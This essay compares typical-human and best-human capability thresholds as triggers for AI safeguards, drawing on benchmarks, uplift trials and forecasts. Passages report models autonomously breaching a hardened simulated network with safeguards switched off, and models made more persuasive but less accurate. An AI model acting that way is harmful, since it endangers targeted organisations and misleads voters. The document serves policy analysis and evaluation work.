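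AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a system is given a photograph and gets five guesses at its category. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the untrained human level by having five people try the task. They scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. The best contest entry of 2010 scored about 72 percent, just below the weakest of the five, and the 2012 winner scored about 85. By 2015 a system had reached 95.5 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for the better of two people who had trained for the task.

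| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | 42 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

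### Why board games may mislead

Three of these four tasks are board games, and AI Impacts warns that other abilities may behave differently. One reason is that people practise some tasks far more than others. A chess champion has studied the game for decades and plays far better than a beginner, but almost nobody practises sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The trained people had labelled a few hundred images before their test, so their best score may be well below what a dedicated person could achieve. If they had trained for longer, AI might have taken years more to get from typical human performance to the best.

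The time AI takes to go from typical to best human performance is the width of that range divided by the speed of progress. Early chess programmers had slow computers and little money, so the same range would take far less time to cross with today's spending. The board-game record therefore does not refute Yudkowsky, whose claim was about how much engineering the crossing requires rather than the time it takes.

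A chess program also had to get good at chess without help from any other skill. A language model learns from text that experts have written on every subject, so it has access to the best people's knowledge from the start. AI Impacts adds that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past would be a poor guide if AI systems began to speed up their own development.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence that AI crosses the human range quickly, though. It relies on five volunteers and one trained person. The trained person labelled 1,500 images, so the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap between that person and the machine. Image classifiers also took more than 14 years to reach the untrained human level.

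### Human groups on an AI capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to date the crossing for modern models across many tasks at once. It started from a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had developed, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

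*expected score* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 2 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it should score about 88 percent. Researchers fit the values to all known scores together, so they can compare two models that never took the same test.

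The Lab added groups of people to the data as if each group were another model, using scores from published human baselines.

| Group | Capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet; GPT-5 was at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

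By these figures, domain experts are exactly halfway between average humans and top performers, and AI takes about five years to go from passing average humans to passing top performers. The forecast extends the recent trend of the leading models in a straight line. Its 95 percent interval runs only from May 2027 to March 2028.

That is very narrow given how little is known about the upper mark. The top performers' position depends on two scores of 90 percent. One is the best player's score on a test of working out where photographs were taken, and the other is a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's score on a mathematics test. Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each. One of the committee's two scores measures how often finance experts agreed with one another and is not a test result.

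The committee's other score is 35 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, working in teams, solved that share in four and a half hours with internet access. The best AI score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Models had overtaken the committee on this test before the start of the year in which the Lab expected them to approach top performers.

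### When average people outranked experts

The dates in the table come from 30 of the 38 benchmarks. The Lab removed eight that are easy for people but have been hard for AI, such as tests of common sense. When it put them back, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happened because different people had taken different tests. Researchers usually give common-sense questions to ordinary people and graduate-level science questions to specialists. The method bases its difficulty rating for a benchmark largely on how badly AI models do on it. An ordinary person who scored 84 percent on trick questions that most models failed therefore looked extremely capable. A chemist who was never given those questions, and who scored 70 percent on chemistry questions that models did better on, looked less capable.

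The Lab tried filling the gaps with estimated scores, which put most expert groups back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than seemed right. The problem would shrink if the same people took both kinds of test, but it would not disappear, because a single scale cannot rank people above a model on one set of tasks and below it on another.

Models passed crowd workers on some technical and factual tests in late 2022, but this did not meet the typical-human standard, which covers ordinary cognitive tasks of every kind. A reader of the Lab's work objected that AI clearly had not passed average humans, generalists or experts, because all of them still have jobs. The Lab replied that its results cover only well-defined technical questions, and that real work involves ambiguity, social context and long projects.

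### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab published a second version with four scales. Each model and human group has four abilities, and each benchmark depends on them to different degrees, as a physics exam depends on both mathematics and reading. A high ability can make up for a low one. The method also accounts for guessing, and it produces a range of plausible values for every ability rather than a single best estimate.

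The Lab named the scales after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every human group. The Lab put the probability of this at 85 to 95 percent, depending on the group.
- On agentic work, meaning long tasks such as repairing software, they had just reached skilled generalists.
- On abstract puzzles, which the Lab calls fluid intelligence, they were probably above average humans and near skilled generalists, but below experts.
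- On older question-answering tests, people were ahead, but only because nobody had given those tests to recent models.

The science result mostly reflects breadth of knowledge. On one chemistry benchmark, people with a PhD in the subject scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. Few chemists know all of chemistry, and a model that does can still be poor at running a research project. On this scale, every model since 2023 scored above the human groups. In the first version, models passed experts in 2025, so the change of method moved the crossing by about two years.

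The data were also sparse. The Lab had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of a benchmark with a model or human group, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Many different combinations of abilities fitted these data equally well, and when the Lab repeated the calculation, it got two different sets of scales.

To get a consistent answer, the Lab added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, generalists at least as good as average humans, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last, unless the scores showed otherwise. With these assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four scales, and the new version predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single scale did.

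The first assumption is reasonable, since people's abilities correlate positively, but it assumes away the odd result about average humans. It also weakens the finding on puzzles. None of the domain experts in the data had taken the tests that define the puzzle scale, so their position on it depends heavily on the assumed ordering. If biologists are no better at abstract puzzles than other graduates, models may already have matched them.

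The ten runs still placed the human groups differently. Six gave the results listed above. The other four placed the human groups much lower on agentic work, so models would soon pass all of them, and somewhat higher on puzzles, where models had not yet passed even the average human. Both versions fitted the scores equally well, so the existing data cannot show whether AI had passed the average human on abstract puzzles by late summer 2026.

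### Newer puzzle results

Later scores suggest that any human lead on puzzles was shrinking quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is one of the tests that define the Lab's puzzle scale, and the average person in its human baseline scored 60 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, scored 91.25 percent, up from 24.03 percent the year before. The contestants had built their systems for these puzzles, so the scores are stronger evidence about what AI can do on the task than about general-purpose models.

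General-purpose models improved too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored low on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking puzzle games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official testing software. With software that kept the model's earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

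The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. Under those conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Some of the apparent weakness was therefore poor memory between moves, which better software largely fixed without any change to the model.

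### The top of mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI reaching the level of the best humans. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

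On 20 November, six months after the Erdős result, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

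Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to put AI above the best humans at proving theorems, unless an earlier human proof turns out to be correct. No mathematician had published a proof in 167 years, but Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, AI will have matched the best human on this problem rather than surpassed everyone.

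Proving a conjecture is also only part of what great mathematicians do. Hassabis wanted an AGI to produce ground-breaking conjectures of its own, but Bernhard Riemann proposed this one. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people value such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody yet knows whether it contains either.

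Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. In Bostrom's book, an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle it. Williams raises the possibility that the skill needed for such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

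Even the second possibility would matter for safety, because some dangerous abilities are close to mathematics and programming. Hacking is one of them.

### A hardened network in five hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build a much harder network called Zero Energy, which follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in.

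In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 74 to 100 percent.

GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand attacks for much longer.

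AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. AISI still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

These results don't show the models' percentile among human hackers, since that would require skilled people to attack the same network under the same conditions. But they show how quickly a test can go from impossible to easy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven months after a model first beat the weakly defended network. A regulator who measured hacking ability once a year could have missed the whole change.

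### The two marks out of order

A single AI skill may enter the human range at the bottom, pass the typical human and reach the best human last. AI as a whole doesn't follow this order, because different skills improve at different times.

When AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, it had not yet matched ordinary people at every task. In September 2026, Legg and his fellow directors at the DeepMind Institute acknowledged that AI still failed at some basic tasks. The Lab estimated that models had only just caught up with skilled generalists on agentic work that month. Those generalists include computer science students who scored 72 percent on everyday computer tasks in software they had not used before.

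The following invented dates show what an uneven profile does to a safety trigger.

| Ability | AI matches a typical person | AI matches the best person |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2022 | 2026 |
| Breaking into networks | 2024 | 2027 |
| Learning a new job over several months | 2029 | 2032 |

In each row, AI reaches the typical human level before the best human level. But a typical-human trigger that requires all three abilities fires only in 2029, three years after AI matches the best humans in mathematics and two years after it matches them in hacking. A ceiling trigger that requires all three fires in 2032. The typical-human trigger therefore fires three years before the ceiling trigger, but still too late to warn of expert hacking.

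A trigger of this kind fires only when the slowest-improving ability reaches the threshold, but the danger may come from an ability that got there earlier. A company could know the exact date of minimal AGI and still not know whether its models were already better than any human at something harmful. The order in which AI passes the typical human and the best human would be more reliable if its abilities were tightly linked, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. The results of 2026 fit this only partly. AI improved at mathematics and hacking in the same months, but both depend on skills that developers have trained intensively, and some simpler abilities lagged behind.

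### Forecasts for the remaining marks

In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, The Decoder reported. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional estimate of 65 percent for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He has estimated that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, so if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. He gave the three-to-six-year estimate before AI solved any of the famous mathematical problems of 2026.

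Hassabis expects AGI sooner, although his definition is closer to full AGI. Kanchwala reported that in October 2026 Hassabis predicted it within two to three years, that is, by late 2028 or late 2029. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, AGI by his definition would follow only one or two years later.

The Lab's four-scale version dates different abilities separately. If recent trends continue, models will pass committees of experts on agentic work by mid-2027. On puzzles, they will reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. These dates come from the six runs that agreed, and the 95 percent intervals extend several years beyond them.

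Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A single event forecast at 10 percent is weak evidence, but Todd found the same tendency on several benchmarks. He had expected FrontierMath scores of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the actual score in September 2026 was 94 percent.

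Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same factor, AGI would arrive two to nine years after October 2026, though a pattern found in short forecasts may not hold for longer ones. Most forecasters underestimated how soon AI would solve hard problems, but Todd notes that they were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

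The length of the gap between minimal and full AGI matters most for precautions that take years. Suppose a developer needs four years to secure its data centres against a foreign intelligence service and starts when it reaches minimal AGI. It would finish two years before full AGI if the gap were six years, and one year after if the gap were three. Combining Legg's forecast with Hassabis's gives a gap of one or two years, so the developer would finish two or three years late.

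## Which standard fits which danger

The time AI takes to cross the human range matters only for dangers that begin within that range. A system that is much better at some tasks than others can become dangerous before it matches ordinary people at everything. Other dangers may require abilities that no human has.

A trigger can be broad, covering every kind of cognitive task, or cover a single ability such as hacking. Legg and Hassabis both had broad ability in mind, so the judgments in the table apply to broad triggers.

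| Danger | Ability that makes the harm possible | Can copies, speed or low cost replace skill? | Typical-human trigger | Ceiling trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices building known weapons | Expert knowledge of one field, explained so that a beginner can use it | Only a little | Probably late | Later still |
| Replacing rare specialists | Close to the best in one field | Only where checking an idea is cheap | Early, unless science runs far ahead of ordinary skills | Late |
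| Cyberattack | A skilled professional's | Mostly | Late | Later still |
| Speeding up AI research | Strong engineering, with people supplying judgement | Partly | Late | Later still |
| Mass persuasion | An ordinary persuader's | Almost entirely | Late | Far too late |
| Displacing workers | An ordinary worker's, one occupation at a time | Low cost is essential | Late for single occupations, about right for the whole economy | Far too late |

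### Helping novices build known weapons

The largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory found little benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without their safety classifiers.

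Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With groups of this size, the organisers would almost certainly have detected a fivefold improvement but would probably have missed a doubling. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The organisers write in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that they deliberately made the conditions very hard, and that the result gives them some confidence that AI had no large effect.

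Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people without scientific training answered written biology questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds did longer coding tasks. AI raised their accuracy about 3.4 times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent and experts with only the internet scored 22.2 percent, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

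The two results differ partly because laboratory work requires manual skill, but the models of 2025 also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the notebooks and chat records from the laboratory trial. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials at a planning stage that required no manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 succeeded at the manual stage. The success rate at that stage could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, so the trial probably understates what a novice with AI could do now.

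The leading model would have crossed a threshold based on virologists before the trial began. Zhang and colleagues report that it had already outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the same troubleshooting test, even on questions in the virologists' own specialities. In mid-2025 the warning would have looked like a false alarm, but if newer models do help novices in the laboratory, it would have given useful time to prepare.

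A broad typical-human trigger would probably come too late for this danger, because models' scientific knowledge is so far ahead of some of their ordinary skills. Extra copies of a model can check one another's advice, but the beginner still has to do the experiments by hand, and they take days. Low cost matters more than extra copies because it lets more people try. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed and twice as many people tried, there would be 2.8 times as many successes.

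A large laboratory effect would not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same factor, because a person who can make a pathogen still has to want to cause harm and avoid being caught. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

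### Replacing rare specialists

Developing a new kind of weapon requires someone close to the top of a field, so a ceiling standard for that field marks the start of the danger much more accurately than a typical-human standard does. It is still met slightly late, because the danger begins when a model can match one of several hundred specialists, before it can match the best of them. A ceiling standard that also covers unrelated abilities, such as composing great symphonies, could be met years after the danger begins.

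Copies of an ordinary model can replace a specialist's judgement only where checking an idea is quick. Suppose one in ten of the specialist's ideas works, compared with one in 1,000 of the model's. The copies can easily produce 1,000 ideas, and if a computer can check each in a minute, they will find a good one in about 17 hours on average. If each idea needs a week in a single laboratory, the search takes about 19 years on average, while the specialist needs about ten weeks.

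A model may make experts more dangerous before it makes novices more dangerous, because experts need less help. A developer that tests only novices could miss this. Neither biology trial tested for it, because the experts in the computer-based study could not use AI.

### Cyberattack

Running many copies of a model at low cost makes up for a lack of skill most easily in hacking, because an attacker can try many targets at once and usually knows immediately whether an attempt has worked. If a model has a 1 percent chance against each of 1,000 companies, it will break into about ten of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs against AISI's hardened network had a median cost of $168, and at that price per attempt, attacking all 1,000 companies would cost $168,000. A human attacker with the same success rate would need years to make that many attempts.

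A trigger based on broad capability would come too late for hacking, whether the standard was typical humans or the best humans. OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in August 2026, when AI still failed at some basic tasks. A typical-human trigger for hacking alone would come far too early, because most adults cannot hack at all. A regulator who wanted a human comparison could use the median professional security tester, but would also have to account for how many attempts the system can make.

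### Speeding up AI research

AI can speed up research well before it can replace researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

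The same organisation found that models were still poor at research judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the organisation asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A trigger that required a model to match a good researcher at everything would have missed the acceleration.

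A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. In Anthropic's example of 81-fold growth in a year, if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up by two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done to double or triple it. Cotra estimates about ten times for late 2026, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times. Both figures are uncertain, since Cotra's depends on a simple economic model and people often misjudge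 their own productivity.

Controlled experiments have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that the results of a follow-up were unreliable because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

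One solution is to compare two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

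Thousands of copies of an AI can write code and propose experiments, but they have to share the company's computers. The copies therefore only partly replace researchers, and skill at choosing experiments remains valuable.

### Mass persuasion

A persuader who can talk to millions of people at once doesn't need to be exceptionally good to be dangerous. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it was not significantly better than the humans. A model from 2023 therefore at least roughly matched ordinary people at short debates, although it was far below them at many other things.

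General ability is also a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer could therefore make a model much more manipulative without moving it closer to either standard.

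Suppose a political canvasser has 20 conversations a day for 250 days a year, or 5,000 a year. A system that has ten million conversations does as much as 2,000 canvassers do in a year. If one conversation in 100 changes a vote, that is 100,000 votes. The real effect could be much smaller, because study participants are paid to keep talking and voters can leave the chat whenever they like.

A typical-human trigger that covers only persuasion best suits the danger of mass persuasion. A system as persuasive as an ordinary person could swing an election if it held enough conversations. A ceiling trigger would not apply to that system, because it requires one as persuasive as history's greatest orator.

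### Displacing workers

Most jobs do not require exceptional ability, so AI could do them long before it met a ceiling trigger. A broad typical-human trigger would also be late for particular occupations. Suppose AI can cheaply do 80 percent of the work in an occupation that employs 100 people. Twenty people can do the rest, so all 100 keep their jobs only if customers want five times as much output. Translators or accountants could lose their jobs this way while AI still fails at some ordinary task unrelated to their work.

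The typical-human standard fits the danger of widespread job loss better. Translators displaced by AI can move to other work as long as ordinary people are still better than AI at something employers will pay for. When a system can learn and do nearly any ordinary cognitive job, they will have no other desk work to move to. A government would want to act before then, because new unemployment insurance or training programmes take years to set up.

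The trigger would need a cost condition, since a system that matches an average worker but costs $5,000 an hour displaces almost nobody. It would also need tests that span more than one session, because employers need workers who retain what they learn from one day to the next. Reynolds gives the example of a model that scores 70 percent on reasoning problems but only 30 percent a day later, after the examiner has closed the session.

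### How much warning each trigger gives

The lead time depends on where in the human range a danger begins. Suppose AI takes *G* months to get from the typical human level to the best human level, and the danger begins after a fraction *f* of that time. A trigger set at the typical human level then gives *fG* months of warning, while one set at the best human level fires (1 − *f*)*G* months late.

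The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's forecast implies a *G* of about 58, and Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts together imply that it could be as short as 12. The table assumes that the danger begins halfway (*f* = 0.5) and that safeguards take 12 months to build.

| | *G* = 58 months | *G* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-human trigger fires | 29 months before the danger | 6 months before |
| Its safeguards are ready | 17 months before | 6 months after |
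| Ceiling trigger fires | 29 months after the danger | 6 months after |
| Its safeguards are ready | 41 months after | 18 months after |

The typical-human trigger leaves more than a year to spare if progress is slow. If progress is fast, it leaves people exposed for half a year, though it still comes 12 months before the ceiling trigger. A regulator can check any other case by dividing the building time by *G*, which gives how far up a danger must begin for the typical-human trigger to be early enough. The danger must begin at least 21 percent of the way up when *G* is 58 (12/58), and at the very top when *G* is 12.

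The fraction can also lie outside the human range, and for hacking it may be negative. If *f* is −0.25 and *G* is 58, the typical-human trigger fires about 15 months after the danger begins. If a danger requires ability well above any human's, with *f* at 1.5, the ceiling trigger gives 29 months of warning and the typical-human trigger gives 87. The developer would spend most of those 87 months maintaining safeguards against something that cannot yet happen.

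### What false alarms cost

Early safeguards cost money, and some dangers never appear. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million a month to build and run. The danger has a 10 percent chance of appearing halfway up the range and a 90 percent chance of never appearing.

With a *G* of 58, the typical-human trigger starts the spending 58 months earlier, which costs an extra $580 million. If the danger is real, the trigger prevents 41 months of exposure. At a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, it prevents 4.1 months on average, so it is worthwhile if a month of exposure does more than about $141 million of damage (580/4.1). With a *G* of 12, it costs an extra $120 million and prevents 1.2 months on average, so the break-even point falls to $100 million.

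A 1 percent monthly chance of a pandemic that does $200 billion of damage costs $2 billion a month on average, which easily justifies the early trigger. Fraud that costs $20 million a month does not justify it if there is only a 10 percent chance that the fraud will ever appear. If the fraud is certain to appear, the early trigger is the better choice, because the break-even point with a *G* of 58 is about $14 million a month.

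These calculations leave out how repeated false alarms change people's response to the next one. They also give equal weight to a developer's costs and the public's losses. A company that pays for the safeguards but doesn't bear the losses from the pandemic will prefer a later trigger than the public would, which is a reason not to let companies choose the trigger alone.

### The case for each standard

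The typical-human standard is strongest where ordinary ability becomes dangerous in large numbers. A million cheap copies of an average persuader or clerk, running around the clock, can change an election or a labour market, though a single one would change little. Regulators can also measure the standard by testing a few thousand volunteers. Another major advantage is that it leaves time for safeguards that are slow to put in place.

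Defenders of the ceiling standard can point out that the world already copes with billions of people of typical ability. Some of the worst dangers, such as a new kind of weapon or a system that outwits skilled overseers, seem to require much more ability than that. Triggering safeguards against these dangers at the typical-human level could impose heavy burdens for years without preventing anything. The ceiling also matters for oversight. Once a system passes it, a developer can no longer hire someone who is able to do the system's work and check it, so the developer needs another method.

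That makes the ceiling a reasonable threshold for a second, stricter set of precautions, but a poor one for the only set, because most of the harms considered here become possible before a system reaches it.

### Human level as a proxy

Both standards can mislead, because a system's failure at some human skill is reassuring only if the system needs that skill to do harm. Chess programs beat the world champion without a grandmaster's intuition by searching far more positions. In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs by surrounding its stones in a way it did not detect. A decent human player would not have had this weakness, yet the program could still beat almost everyone.

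A regulator could instead measure how much harm people can do with a system. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same task. Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

Because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. They suggest setting that effect at a *U* of 5, which means that people do five times as well with AI as without it. On the virology test in the computer-based trial, *U* was about 5.4 (27.7/5.1). The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial was 1.4, and even the top of its interval was well below 5. Testing AI alone shows whether the person contributes anything or only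 passes on the model's answer.

An increase in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent gives the same ratio, *U*, as an increase from 10 to 50 percent, though the consequences could be very different. If only people with AI succeed, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has created a new capability, but in a small trial one lucky participant could produce the same result. The ratio also requires a human user, so it does not cover a system that acts on its own.

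Uplift trials are also slow. Active Site ran its trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results the following February, when the models it used were no longer the newest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials when the prediction looks worrying. This works only if the benchmarks stay informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

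Uplift trials test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but a system that can do whatever ordinary people do might cause harm in ways nobody has modelled. A broad typical-human threshold would at least prompt someone to look for those harms. It would miss a narrow system with an unforeseen dangerous skill, however, so it is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a substitute for tests of particular dangers.

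*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that capabilities are only a proxy for risk. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of disaster per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record, so the Forum considers capability thresholds a practical compromise.

### Separate and staged triggers

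Experts already favoured separate triggers for separate dangers in 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project that involved the University of Oxford, invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. These were some of the average ratings:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
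| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| Different capabilities need different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Capability thresholds should rest on models of how harm would occur | 1.05 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Companies should pause if they cannot build adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
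| Capability thresholds should rest on uplift studies | 0.61 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts did not choose between typical and best humans, but their answers fit poorly with a single threshold for all dangers. They also agreed (1.06) that thresholds are difficult to set because there are no accepted models of how harm would occur, which supports keeping a broad trigger as a backstop. Participants from private companies worried less about the limits of testing than others did (0.67 against 1.46). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were the right tool, so their questions may have made thresholds seem more desirable than they are.

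Staged triggers reduce the cost of false alarms by putting the cheap work first. Suppose safeguards take eight months to design, at $1 million a month, and four months to build, at $10 million a month. With a *G* of 58 and a danger halfway up the range, a developer could start designing at the typical-human level and wait to build until a system is 40 percent of the way up. Construction would begin about 23 months after the first trigger and finish nearly two months before the danger. If the developer learned before construction began that the danger was impossible, it would have spent $8 million instead of $48 million.

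With a *G* of 12, the danger begins only six months after AI reaches the typical-human level, and the design would have to start six months before AI reaches that level. Stages inside the human range therefore come too late. When progress is fast, thresholds work better if they are set below the typical human and tied to early signs of the particular danger.

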